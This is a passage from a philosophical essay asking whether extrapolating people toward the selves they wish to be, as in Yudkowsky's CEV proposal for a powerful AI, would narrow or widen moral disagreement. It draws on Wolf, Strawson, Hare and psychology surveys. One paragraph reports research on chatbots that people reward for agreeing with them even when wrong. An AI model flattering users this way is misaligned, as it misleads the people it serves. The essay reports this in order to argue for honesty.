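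Both Aristotle's hero and the saint speak the truth even when it offends people, and neither bears grudges, though Aristotle's hero forgets an injury because remembering it is beneath him, while the saint forgives because he believes he needs forgiveness himself. But the two ideals conflict over how highly to think of oneself and whether to accept help, so on these points a person who improves by one ideal gets worse by the other. If a proud man admires St Francis and a timid man admires Aristotle's hero, making each more like the person he wishes he were would at first make the two men more alike, but would then make them differ again, with the once-proud man now the humbler of the two.

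In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas tried to keep both magnanimity and humility as virtues. He held that magnanimity makes a man think himself worthy of great things when he considers the gifts God has given him, and that humility makes him think little of himself when he considers his own failings. One person can certainly do both, but he owes everything he is proud of to God, and Aristotle's magnanimous man is ashamed of such debts. Aquinas combined the two ideals by changing Aristotle's, much as Strawson would have predicted.

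### Whether to want to be a saint

Yudkowsky thought the wish to be a better person was probably universal. Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982) gave reasons to doubt this if "better" means morally better. Wolf defined a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and said she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were moral saints.

She described two kinds of moral saint. The Loving Saint finds his happiness in other people's happiness and gives himself to them gladly. The Rational Saint wants the same things as the rest of us but sacrifices them to duty and feels the loss. Either way, someone who spends every hour feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. Some good qualities also conflict with a saint's outlook. A sarcastic wit depends on a certain resignation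 about people's faults, while a saint has to keep looking for the best in them. And a saint could not justify the labour of making an elaborate duck pâté when it could do more good elsewhere.

Wolf considered the objection that any consuming passion crowds out other things, as a swimmer's does when she trains for the Olympics. She thought morality was different because the desire to be as good as possible ranks above a person's other desires and demotes them, whereas the swimmer's passion is just stronger than her other desires. The Loving Saint gives up his fishing trip without a pang, which makes one wonder whether he ever really loved fishing.

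Wolf thought that taking Katharine Hepburn or Jane Austen as a role model was just as rational and as good as taking Mother Teresa, though she did not deny that Mother Teresa was morally better. We make such judgements from what she called the point of view of individual perfection, from which we ask what kind of person it would be good to be. Moral goodness has some value from this point of view, but more of it is not always better.

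Adams replied that real saints are nothing like this. Francis was eccentric rather than bland, and people left everything to follow him. Albert Schweitzer kept a piano at his mission in Africa and played it even before he learned that his playing could raise money. Adams thought Wolf wrongly assumed that a perfect person must make every action as good as possible, which would make taking a nap a moral defect. He also thought sainthood was essentially religious. Saints believe that the goodness they pass on comes from a boundless source, so they do not see themselves as facing an endless task alone, and they have time for things that need not be done. Since God presumably cares about beauty as well as morals, a saint could be an artist like Fra Angelico or Bach.

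This is a good answer to the charge of dullness, but Adams was defending a different kind of saint from the one Wolf attacked. He agreed with her that total devotion to morality, as she defined it, would be a mistake, and he called it idolatry. His more attractive saint depends on a God with wide interests, so his defence does little for readers who don't believe in one. Ryan (2023), in *Hip to Be Square*, relied less on religion. He described someone who goes from country to country finding homes for people, giving children reading lessons and joking with patients, and asked why anyone would call that life barren. Wolf's intuition is that such a life lacks something, and Ryan, whose intuition is that it is flourishing, admitted that he risked merely swapping intuitions with her.

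All three mention St Francis and reason carefully. They would probably agree about which people are morally best, but they disagree about whom to wish to be. If an AI made Wolf more like the person she wishes she were, she would not become more of a saint. Wolf and Ryan, each changed in this way, might well disagree about how much of the world's labour should go into making pâté.

### Whom everyone admires

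Even Wolf thought that moral saints, if there were any, would be noble and admirable. Perhaps people who can't agree on how to describe a good person could still agree on examples. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski built a moral theory on this idea in *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017). As Ryan explains, she borrowed from a theory of how words get their meaning. People could point to water and talk about it long before anyone knew its chemistry, because by "water" they meant stuff like that, whatever it turned out to be. In the same way, Zagzebski thinks, we can point to the people we admire on reflection, say that a good person is a person like that, and study them to find out what makes them good. If she is right, Fred and Steve don't need to agree on a definition of a better person, as long as they would point to the same people.

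It isn't clear that people would agree on whom to admire. As Kirkpatrick notes in *Existentialism and Exemplars*, Zagzebski herself acknowledges that "different kinds of exemplars dominate different cultures". Another critic, Alkis Kotsonis, objects that people's surroundings always influence whom they admire, so a morality built on admiration will vary with culture and perhaps with gender. Kirkpatrick thinks the problem also arises within a single culture. She draws on Simone de Beauvoir, who argued that stories about admirable women often taught women to accept ideals that oppressed them. Zagzebski can partly answer these objections, because she thinks a culture can criticise and change what it admires, as has happened with racism and sexual harassment. That gives some hope of agreement later, but an AI has to begin with the people its subjects admire now.

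The comparison with water also assumes that exemplars share an underlying nature. Pointing to samples of water worked because they were all the same substance. Zagzebski's exemplars include saints, heroes and sages, who may have no common nature. If we compared Aristotle's great-souled man with St Francis, we might find that they share courage and truthfulness and not much else.

People can admire someone without wishing to be like them, so even complete agreement about whom to admire would leave open whom they wish to be. Adams admired Edvard Munch's paintings and could imagine wanting Munch's skill, but he would not have wanted to be a person who used it to express what Munch expressed. Strawson noticed that people often respond most warmly to lives as unlike their own as possible, and thought this partly explained the appeal of novels and biographies. The wished-for-self clause depends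 on whom people wish they were, so the admiration that Wolf and Ryan both express for moral saints does not settle how the clause would change either of them.

People might agree more readily about whom they would hate to become. Kirkpatrick points out that existentialist writers often used negative exemplars, characters who show the reader how not to live. Such agreement would suit Yudkowsky's procedure, which makes it easier to forbid things than to require them. But one of her examples is Nietzsche's last man, a comfortable creature who has given up every aim beyond small pleasures and good health. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the prophet describes him to a crowd as a warning, and the crowd asks to be turned into last men.

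### The rules that any society needs

Strawson thought people with opposed ideals have a common interest in rules. Nearly every ideal requires some kind of society. A soldier cannot win honour without an army, and even a hermit depends on people who leave him in peace. No society can exist unless its members mostly keep certain rules, so everyone with an ideal has a reason to want some rules to be in force. Strawson assigned these rules to morality and the pictures of ideal lives to the wider region of the ethical.

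Strawson did not think this was all there is to morality. A slave has little reason to accept rules that serve only his master. A rule makes a moral demand on someone only if it belongs to a system that also makes demands on other people in his interest, and only if people in general acknowledge some of those demands as real obligations. De Mesel and Cuypers (2024), in *Strawson's Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes*, say that these two conditions produce the reciprocity that our ordinary idea of morality contains. Strawson expected almost any such system to include justice, some duty to help others and not to injure them, and some form of honesty, all of which Russell and Lawrence could agree on.

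The philosopher Basil Mitchell thought this common core was too thin. In *Liberal Humanism*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives, he argued that the core requires a society to have some rules about property, for example, but doesn't specify which ones. People who object to heavy taxes on the rich and people who demand them both appeal to justice. Even standards of honesty vary, since politeness may matter more than accuracy in a small farming community, where people tell a stranger who asks how far it is to the next village whatever they think he would like to hear. A society has to draw on some ideal of how people should live to get from the core to actual rules, so the disagreement about ideals returns.

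### How far an ideal reaches

Some differences between ideals are still harmless. Mitchell noticed that Strawson's list mixes answers to "how shall I live?" with answers to "how should a person live?". Someone who loves wild places can build a life around them without thinking that anyone else should, but the ideal that people should love one another can hardly be regarded as a private taste. An ideal may also concern only one's own life and yet be impossible to achieve alone. It therefore helps to sort ideals by whether they concern only one's own life, need other people's cooperation, or prescribe how everyone should live.

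Suppose a woman's ideal is a life of silent contemplation, and her brother's is to be an Olympic swimmer. Each ideal concerns only the life of the person who holds it. If an AI made them both more like the people they wished they were, each would want their chosen life more strongly, but neither ideal would give them a reason to object to the other's life. They may still quarrel over their mother's inheritance, but they could have the same quarrel if they both wanted to swim.

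Marriage is different because it depends on other people. Mitchell discusses the ideal of marriage as a covenant for life. A man who holds this ideal may have no wish to tell others how to live, but he wants his marriage to be binding, and that depends partly on his wife, the courts and the neighbours. Mitchell argues that when everyone accepts divorce as an easy remedy, the idea of a lifelong covenant grows weaker even for those who believe in it, until they may have to cut themselves off from the rest of society to preserve it. Other people want to be free to leave a marriage and begin again. One country's law and customs cannot fully suit both groups, and the closer people on each side come to their ideal, the more they will care which law prevails.

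An ideal about how everyone should live produces conflict even when everyone else's ideals concern only their own lives. Someone who believes that all people should keep the Sabbath wants restaurants closed on that day. A cook who only wants to be a great cook has no views about how he should live, but she wants to open her restaurant that day, so they can't both get what they want.

A description of the person someone admires often doesn't show how far the ideal extends to other people. A monk who admires humility may want it only for himself, or he may believe that pride is ruining everybody and that cities should stop putting up statues. Aristotle's man needs at least some cooperation, because he cannot receive great honours unless people are willing to give them. So just counting the different kinds of person people admire would exaggerate the conflict between them. The AI would also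 have to find out what each admirer wants from everyone else.

Strawson hoped that different people would live out different ideals side by side, and he felt most at home in a liberal society, where no single ideal takes over the common morality. Mitchell replied that this liberal view is itself an ideal for everyone. A serious Christian or Marxist does not see his beliefs as an optional addition to the common rules, and a society that treats them that way has already decided against him. Strawson had anticipated this objection, writing that a person who values diversity is the natural, though perhaps sympathetic, enemy of anyone who wants to make one vision of life binding on all.

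### Hare's fanatic

The hardest version of this enemy appears in R. M. Hare's *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963), a chapter of his book *Freedom and Reason*. Hare's fanatic is willing to sacrifice people's interests, including his own, to an ideal. Firm commitment alone does not make someone a fanatic in the ordinary sense. *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* points out that a peaceful and tolerant person may also have an unshakable ideal. The contemplative in her hut, who troubles no one, may be such a person.

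Hare developed an argument meant to persuade almost anybody who uses the word "ought" seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his example, in which A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B says only that he is going to have A locked up, we may have no argument against him. But if B says that he *ought* to, he relies on a principle that covers every similar case, including his own debt to C. He does not want C to imprison him, so he cannot sincerely accept the principle. The argument also holds if B is not in debt, because the principle would still require his imprisonment if he were in A's position.

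Hare asks whether a Nazi who says that Jews ought to be killed would prescribe his own death if he were a Jew. Most people could not honestly say yes, but the fanatic sincerely does.

Putting himself in the victim's place does not move the fanatic, because it shows only that he would want to live, which he already knows. He thinks this want should give way to the ideal, as everybody else's should, so he is consistent. The argument works on B because B cares more about staying out of prison than about punishing debtors. It fails with anyone who cares more about his ideal than about anything that could happen to him. More information would not help unless it changed the ideal. A fanatic with perfect knowledge would understand exactly what his victims suffer and still follow his ideal, much as Bennett's Himmler felt pity and overrode it.

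In 1963 Hare accepted that such fanatics were beyond the reach of moral argument, but took comfort in believing that there were very few of them. According to *Ideas Endangering Peace*, a newspaper report in Papers Past of a lecture he gave in New Zealand, he thought nationalists were much easier to deal with. A nationalist puts his own country's interests above everyone else's, and has to justify this by pointing to differences between nations that are often trivial. The fanatic does not favour himself or his side, so this objection doesn't work against him. Hare could still explain why a liberal, who lets others pursue their ideals as long as they leave room for his, need not tolerate someone who won't leave that room, but this gives the fanatic no reason to change.

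Hare later tried to close the gap by treating an ideal as one more preference, in work from 1972 onwards and most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that anyone who asks what people ought to do has to imagine being each person affected and take on that person's preferences as if they were his own. Ideals then count according to how many people hold them and how strongly. The Nazi's desire for a world without Jews would outweigh the desire of millions of people to stay alive only if it were incredibly strong. If he puts it first anyway, he is giving it extra weight because it is his, which Hare regarded as a kind of egoism.

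Under this reply, a cruel ideal would prevail if enough people held it with enough passion, as in Rawls's case of the majority that abhors other people's religious practices. The reply also relies on a claim about the meaning of the words "I" and "ought" that few philosophers accepted, and Hare conceded that anyone can escape the argument by declining to make moral judgements. *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"*, a summary on the site Moral Apologetics of a book by Hare's son, reports that the elder Hare admitted he could not fit ideals into his theory, and that the philosopher Allan Gibbard argued that Hare's proof fails if it has to cover them.

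People who have an ideal do not usually think it matters because they want it. A woman who believes that everyone should live honestly wants them to do so even if she one day stops caring about honesty. If someone tells her that her ideal will count in proportion to its popularity and the strength of her feelings, she may reasonably answer that he has mistaken it for a craving. Mitchell quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that nobody can genuinely hold an ideal and also "subordinate it completely to some resultant of all ideals".

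## The argument that idealising can widen disagreement

People whose ideals differ as much as Wolf's and Ryan's would still have to live with whatever a single powerful AI does. If the AI first makes each of them more like the person they wish they were, it may find them further apart than they are today. The reasoning behind this worry has five steps:

1. People hold different personal ideals.
2. Enough of the difference would survive if they knew more and reflected better.
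3. A person's ideal steers the extrapolation of that person's wishes.
4. The ideals bear on outcomes that people have to share.
5. So people's extrapolated wishes will conflict, perhaps more than their present wishes do.

The first four claims, if true, give good reason to expect that extrapolated wishes will conflict. They do not show that this conflict will be worse than today's, because none of them is about how much people disagree now.

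Surveys can help show whether people's ideals really differ, and philosophers disagree about whether knowledge and reflection would bring those ideals together. Premises 3 and 4 depend more on the design of a scheme such as CEV and on what people want from one another.

### Whether the ideal steers the extrapolation

CEV is designed to let a person's ideals affect the result. The AI extrapolates him as more like the person he wishes he were, and it also takes into account which of his desires he wants it to count. A man who admires toughness could therefore have the AI weaken his pity and then ignore whatever is left.

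Yudkowsky expected this steering to bring people together. When readers asked how the AI would force people's wishes to cohere, he answered that it would not force anything, and gave some reasons they might cohere anyway. Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and others come from impulses that would play a smaller part in the people we wish we were. His main example was hatred. He argued that the wishes of groups that hate each other, such as Israelis and Palestinians or Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, cancel out, while those of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up like the light in a laser.

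This reply relies on premise 3, because ideals can bring people together only if they steer the extrapolation. Whether they do then depends on what the ideals are. If nearly everyone wishes to be more like Gandhi, the clause will remove a great deal of conflict. Even so, two people who love everyone may disagree about whether to make people comfortable or free them from caring about comfort.

The later version of CEV on Arbital seems to escape premise 3, since it leaves out the wished-for-self clause. But in its own example, a man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does so out of the goodness of his heart. If he saw a printout of all his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind.

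He learns from the printout only that he is bitter. He changes his mind because he doesn't want to be someone who bans things out of bitterness. Another man might read the same printout, think that green shoes deserve bitterness, and keep campaigning. So a person's ideal can affect the result even when the procedure gives him only facts about himself. Arbital's version also adds some self-control, which, as Arbital acknowledges, raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. Using each person's ideal to decide this in effect restores the wished-for-self clause, while having the programmers decide for everybody imposes their own ideal.

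It is less clear how strongly the ideal steers. In CEV, even a momentary whim counts for something, though a future self's horror at it may outweigh it. People may also differ in how much steering they would accept. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will come to agree about what is good, treats this as an open choice. One person may accept wherever reflection leads, while another wants to stay close to his present preferences. The essay suggests that many people would see their idealised self as "an undesirably alien creature". Extrapolating such people as they wish to be extrapolated would presumably change their preferences only a little.

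People can also have very different ideals of character and still want much the same things done about public questions. Hoping to become humble does not give someone a view about the hospital budget. The AI would have to work out what a humbler version of that person would want, which may not differ much from what the person wants now. Aristotle's great-souled man and a Christian saint would both want to repair a dam that was about to burst.

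### Whether people have to share the outcome

Many disagreements don't cause conflict. In Arbital's pizza example, people can disagree forever about toppings because each of them can have a different pizza. Arbital also imagines two people who ask for juice when their helper can bring only one kind. A taste in juice is no deeper than a taste in toppings, but here one person's choice limits the other's. Whether a difference causes conflict therefore depends partly on how much is available.

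A very powerful AI might make so much available that many present conflicts could become as harmless as the disagreement over toppings. Forethought gives the example of a world where most people want a future that is good by ordinary standards, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority got the Milky Way and the minority got all the other galaxies within reach, each group would have a future close to the best it could imagine.

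Such a division works only if each group mainly cares about what happens in its own part. The essay *CEV: a utilitarian critique* mentions people who want to spread life throughout the universe regardless of the suffering involved, and others who want to keep nature free from human interference. Someone who wants nature left alone everywhere loses something as soon as her neighbours settle their first planet. Giving her a galaxy of her own does not help much, because she still cares about what happens in the rest of the universe.

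People with such ideals may work together for a long time before they notice the problem. Forethought imagines two lists of improvements to the world, each ranked by a different moral view. Both start with ending easily curable diseases, then extreme poverty. But eventually the lists may have no more items in common, and pursuing a near-perfect future on one view would rule out a near-perfect future on the other.

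Carlsmith makes a similar point in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), borrowing a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. The train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area run together from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it does not matter which train you take over that stretch. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarian and religious moralities agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But Alexander suggests that, taken to the extreme, utilitarian morality would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would mean singing praises all day in giant cubes of semiprecious stones.

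How much this matters for CEV depends on how much the AI does. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want it to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to humanity. An AI that stopped there might act only on the shared items at the top of the lists. An AI that arranged more of the future would more often have to act where the lists differ.

Even a modest AI could not leave everything to individuals. Yudkowsky rejected, as a starting point, an AI that would grant each person's own wish. Somebody would first have to decide who counts as an individual and how one individual's wishes may affect another's, and individuals wishing separately could not revise these decisions later. He was especially worried about infants, because the mind of a six-month-old may contain no wish to grow into an ordinary human being, even though its genes steer it that way and its parents want it to.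 An AI that extrapolated the infant alone might turn it into something very strange. Some people care so much about individual rights that they would accept this, but most parents would be appalled. Having more galaxies to share would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what may happen to the same child.

Premise 4 is therefore false of many ideals, but it holds for those that concern the whole world or the rules for preventing people from interfering with one another.

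### Ana and Boris

An invented example shows when idealising people makes their disagreement worse. Suppose a society has to decide what percentage of its common resources to spend on relieving need. The rest will go to great works, such as cathedrals and observatories. Let *p* be the percentage a person wants now, and *a* the percentage that person's ideal self would want. Extrapolation moves the person from one towards the other by a degree *t*, where 0 means no change and 1 means becoming the ideal self completely. The extrapolated wish is then

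(1 − *t*)*p* + *ta*

Ana wants to spend 55 per cent on relieving need. She wishes she were more compassionate, and her ideal self would spend 90. Boris wants to spend 45 per cent. He admires people who build things that last for centuries, and his ideal self would spend 10.

| Degree of extrapolation (*t*) | Ana's wish | Boris's wish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 45 |
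| 1 | 90 | 10 | 80 |

Today Ana and Boris could settle on 50 without much trouble. They are close because neither lives up to their ideal. Ana enjoys a good opera house more than she thinks she should, and Boris feels whenever he passes a beggar that the cathedral could wait. Each regards this as a weakness. When the AI removes these weaknesses, Ana and Boris no longer agree.

Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is weak evidence of where they would end up. But Forethought pictures reflection as at least partly a random walk, whereas a personal ideal is more like a destination, and people who disagree now may share the same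 ideal.

Suppose instead that Ana now wants 90 and Boris 10. Ana grew up poor and resents every new museum, but she wishes she were less resentful, and her ideal self would spend 60. Boris likes to see his name on buildings, but he would prefer to be less vain, and his ideal self would spend 50. Full extrapolation reduces the gap from 80 to 10.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe something like this in people's wishes about AI. People tend to reward a chatbot for agreeing with them even when they are wrong, but they say they want one that is accurate and honest. Two people with opposite false beliefs will therefore approve of opposite answers, although both would want the true one on reflection. Kazeev and Phan conclude that developers should train AI to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and the law, and should not simply follow people's preferences. However,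 people with very different ideals for themselves can all want an accurate tool. Kazeev and Phan also leave plenty of room for disagreement within these limits. Advice about schooling, for example, might aim at higher earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and accuracy alone does not settle which.

The two cases of Ana and Boris both follow the rule that full idealisation widens a disagreement exactly when people's ideals are farther apart than their present wishes. When *t* is 1, present wishes no longer count, so the gap is the distance between the ideals. The disagreement can therefore shrink even if people's ideals are very different, as long as their present wishes differ more. So knowing that people's ideals are far apart is not enough to tell whether CEV would widen their disagreement.

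When idealisation is partial, to degree *t*, Ana's wish minus Boris's equals (1 − *t*) times their present difference plus *t* times the difference between their ideals. If Ana wants more relief than Boris both now and ideally, the gap changes steadily from its present size to its final one. But Ana's ideal self may want less than Boris's. Suppose they begin at 55 and 45 again, but Ana's ideal self would spend 20 and Boris's 70. As the AI extrapolates their wishes, the gap closes when *t* is one sixth and both want about 49, then widens to 50 at full idealisation.

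Yudkowsky was willing to let the AI vary how far it extrapolated to look for a distance at which people's wishes cohere. In this last case, it could stop at one sixth and report that Ana and Boris agree. But they would agree only because their views cross at that point, and neither would have any particular reason to keep the view they briefly shared.

The two may also accept different amounts of extrapolation. In the original case, if Ana accepts full extrapolation but Boris will go only a fifth of the way, she ends at 90 and he at 38. The gap of 52 is smaller than if both had gone all the way, but an AI that split the difference would choose 64, well above the 50 on which they could have settled at the start. The person more willing to be idealised would therefore have more influence on the result.

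### What the numbers leave out

The model measures the distance between two wishes but not their strength. If Ana and Boris hardly care about the budget, a gap of 80 may cause little conflict, while two fanatics may fight over a gap of 10. Strength matters in CEV, where a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Idealising people can change the strength of a wish as well as its content. If idealising Boris makes him live for great buildings, he will probably mind more about losing one.

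A number also leaves out a person's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises models of preference for recording what people choose but not why, which makes serious moral disagreements look like differences of taste. Two people may both want to spend 50 per cent on relieving need, one because she thinks beauty matters as much as hunger, and the other because he suspects officials would steal anything more. If both learned that the officials were honest, he might move to 80 per cent, but she would stay at 50.

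Ana's ideal might also change as she does. In the model, her ideal self wants 90 throughout, but a more compassionate Ana may admire people she has never thought of admiring now. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that people changed in the ways Yudkowsky describes would stop wanting what they had already learned, and would wish to "become even different people". The rule would then apply to their final ideals, if they ever arrived at any, and comparing the ideals they hold today could lead us to overestimate or underestimate how much they would eventually disagree.

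Ana and Boris also never meet in the model, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate people who had "grown up farther together". Suppose that after becoming their ideal selves at 90 and 10, they talked for a few years and each moved a quarter of the way towards the other. They would then want 70 and 30, which would halve the gap between them. But people do not always move closer when they talk. After Russell and Lawrence talked, each was more convinced than before that the other had nothing to say.

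Finally, with only one scale, every point Ana gains is a point Boris loses. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that when people respond to a conflict by working out their options and values in more detail, they can turn a situation where one side's gain is the other's loss into one where both can gain. Ana might discover that she cares about hunger and illness but not subsidised holidays, and Boris that he wants one cathedral but not a fifth stadium. They could then drop the holidays and the stadium, and both be happier with the same 50 per cent. This gives some hope even where the gap doesn't narrow, though less if Boris's ideal requires the money that Ana's would spend on the sick.

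### Uncertainty within a person and disagreement between people

Yudkowsky's remark that extrapolating the wish to be better "can amplify, or reduce, Fred's spread" is about the different ways Fred might turn out, not about whether he would agree with anyone else. Suppose Ana and Boris are each torn between two ideals, one that would lead them to spend 90 per cent on relieving need and one that would lead them to spend 10. Each has a very wide spread, but the AI cannot predict that they will disagree, since they are as likely to agree as to disagree if they choose independently. Now suppose Ana settles on the first ideal and Boris on the second. Neither has any spread left, and they are certain to be 80 percentage points apart.

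The wish to be better can therefore make each individual more predictable while making the group more divided. In CEV, the greater certainty can even make the division count for more, because Yudkowsky's measure of coherence gives less weight to muddled opposition and more to wishes backed by strong emotions or a settled philosophy. The present Boris is muddled: he resents the money spent on beggars when he looks at the cathedral, and resents the cathedral when he meets a beggar. He would therefore not count for much against a popular plan to help the poor. His ideal self has no such doubts and would oppose the plan wholeheartedly, so his opposition would count for more.

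## Evidence on what people wish to be

Ana and Boris are fictional, but psychologists have asked thousands of real people how they would like to change, what they think a good person is like, and how much happiness or freedom they would choose. The answers are mainly evidence about whether people hold different personal ideals, which is the first step in the argument that idealising can widen disagreement.

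### Whether people wish to be morally better

Most people would like to be different in some way. In a 2016 study, 78 per cent of participants wanted more of at least one of five broad personality traits, such as extraversion or conscientiousness, according to Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that everyone wishes to be better, if "better" need not mean morally better.

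In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well the same questions about them. Both groups wanted changes in honesty, compassion and fairness less than changes in anxiety, sociability and productiveness.

Part of the explanation may be that people think they are good enough already. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* describes a survey of 187,957 people in 11 European countries, who thought that words like "honest" and "faithful" described them better than "clever" and "wise" did. But Sun and Goodwin found the same pattern after allowing for how people rated their current traits, so this can't be the whole explanation.

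Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, asked 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 "character strengths", which are positive traits such as creativity, kindness and perseverance. On average, people wanted more of all 24, including the moral ones. Their wish to increase honesty, fairness, kindness and forgiveness was weaker than for most of the other strengths, and their wish to increase bravery, hope and zest was stronger. About a thousand of the German speakers could also choose one of the five strengths they most wanted to increase and work on it for eight weeks. Sixteen per cent chose self-regulation, and fewer than one per cent chose fairness.

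Gander and Wagner found that a strength's connection with well-being predicted how much people wanted more of it, but its moral value did not. They did not conclude that people avoid moral traits as such. They estimated moral value rather indirectly, from how closely people's ratings of themselves on a strength matched their ratings of their own moral character, and with only 24 strengths to compare they could have missed a modest effect. Their participants may also have cared about well-being more than most people do. The German speakers had signed up for a programme that promised to increase it, and the English speakers were visiting a website that offers free character tests.

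Other work also suggests that people judge moral improvement partly by what it would do for them. Sun, Wilt, Meindl and two colleagues (2023) asked 1,818 people to describe one change that would make them more moral. PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023) reports that people felt more motivated to make a change if they thought they would benefit from it themselves, and that benefits to others mattered less. The researchers pointed out that they had asked about changes people would like to make, which may differ from changes people are already trying to make. *What's in It for Me?* (2025) attributes the low priority people give moral improvement to how much they think it would reduce their well-being, compared with other kinds of improvement.

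These beliefs could be false. A man might not try to be more honest because he thinks honesty would make him miserable. If he is wrong, an AI that extrapolated what he would want if he knew more might find a stronger wish to be honest than he has today. The wish might be weaker than it is today if he is right.

In an article from London Business School, Sun's co-author Berman says that "we want other people to be good" but don't seem very interested in our own goodness. This is hard to reconcile with Sun and Goodwin's study, in which people who rated someone they knew well also gave moral change a low priority. These raters may have thought their friends were honest enough, and might have answered differently about a stranger or a politician.

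If people mostly wish for more energy, calm and self-control, the wished-for-self clause would do less to promote peace than Yudkowsky hoped. He expected it to weaken hatred, but more energy and self-control can also help someone carry on a feud. The clause might also divide people less than a comparison of Aristotle's great-souled man with St Francis suggests, because one person's wish to worry less does not conflict with anyone else's wishes.

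### Agreement about the virtues

People may still have a picture of a good person, even if becoming one is a low priority for them. The psychologist Lawrence Walker suspected that researchers who looked for a single picture were combining virtues that no one person could have together, much as Strawson thought that combining ideals changes them. Martin Luther King pursued justice, Mother Teresa cared for the poor, and Oskar Schindler risked his life to protect Jews during the Holocaust. They may not have had the same kind of character.

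Walker and Hennig (2004) asked 805 adults to list the attributes of people who are exceptionally just, brave or caring. They then had 401 undergraduates rate how typical these attributes were and describe each type's personality. They also gave 240 undergraduates a sorting task to find out which types people implicitly distinguish. They concluded that moral excellence can take quite different forms.

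The study's design made some of this divergence likely, because Walker and Hennig named three virtues and asked what people with each one are like. Two participants could agree completely that a brave person is bold and a caring person is gentle, but disagree about which they would rather be. Walker and Hennig did not ask about that preference, so their results do not show whether the participants have different ideals.

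The best-known evidence for agreement comes from religious and philosophical texts. *Shared Virtue* (Dahlsgaard, Peterson and Seligman, 2005) examines what Confucianism, Taoism, Buddhism, Hinduism, Athenian philosophy, Judaism, Christianity and Islam teach about moral behaviour and the good life. Six virtues recurred across these traditions: courage, justice, humanity, temperance, wisdom and transcendence (roughly, a connection to something larger than oneself).

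This is evidence against the idea that each culture invents its virtues from nothing. But the sources are the writings of sages and religious teachers, whose followers may have admired other things, and the six names are very broad. Aristotle's great-souled man and St Benedict's humble monk both come from traditions on the list, Athenian philosophy and Christianity. The two men could agree on all six words and still disagree about whether a good man should accept honours or believe himself lower than everyone else.

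### Loyalty or honesty first

Even people who mean the same thing by the names of the virtues can rank them differently. Suppose a survey asks two nurses, Nadia and Piotr, to rate the importance of several virtues out of ten. Nadia gives honesty ten and loyalty nine, Piotr does the reverse, and their other answers are identical. The results would suggest that they have nearly the same ideal.

One night a friend of theirs gives a patient the wrong dose. The patient recovers, but the hospital holds an inquiry and asks both nurses what they saw. If each acts on the virtue they put first, Nadia will describe the mistake and Piotr will say he noticed nothing. On most days they behave alike, because honesty and loyalty rarely conflict, so the one-point difference in their ratings affects what they do only when they can't satisfy both.

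Like Ana and Boris, Nadia and Piotr now disagree less than their ideals do. Nadia sometimes covers for a friend because she dreads a quarrel, and Piotr sometimes tells the truth because he is a poor liar. Without these weaknesses, they would disagree more firmly about whether the hospital should require nurses to report one another, and the hospital can have only one rule.

Even people who rank the virtues in the same order may not share an ideal. If Nadia also came to put loyalty first, she might think she owed it to her patients, while Piotr thought he owed it to his friends. They would still give different evidence to the inquiry. So a survey can show that people share an ideal only if it asks about particular cases, or at least about choices between virtues.

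In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek measured how much people relied on five kinds of moral concern: preventing harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. In four studies, liberals consistently gave more weight to harm and fairness than to the other three, while conservatives weighed all five more equally. A liberal and a conservative may therefore both count loyalty as a virtue and still disagree about how much fairness to give up for it. But the studies measured how people make moral judgements, and a person's ideal for himself may differ from the standards he applies to others.

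### Finding one's own values in other people

Readers judge Fred's hatred and his lust differently, perhaps because of their own ideals. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement by asking about a person's *true self*, the deepest and most essential part of who they are. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider good than in behaviour they consider bad, and that their own moral values influence these judgements.

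The samples were small, with 130 people in the first study and 201 in the second, which compared liberals with conservatives. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. For the political comparison, participants read about eight people who had changed. Four had changed in a direction the researchers classed as conservative, by becoming patriotic, religious, monogamous or heterosexual. The other four had changed in a direction classed as liberal, for example from being greedy to being generous, or from being sexist to believing in equality. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how far each change was the person's true self emerging.

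| Participants | Changes classed as liberal | Changes classed as conservative |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Each side saw changes towards its own values as more reflective of a person's true self. The pattern was much stronger than the one Newman and colleagues found in 2014, perhaps partly because they had made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative", while Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent.

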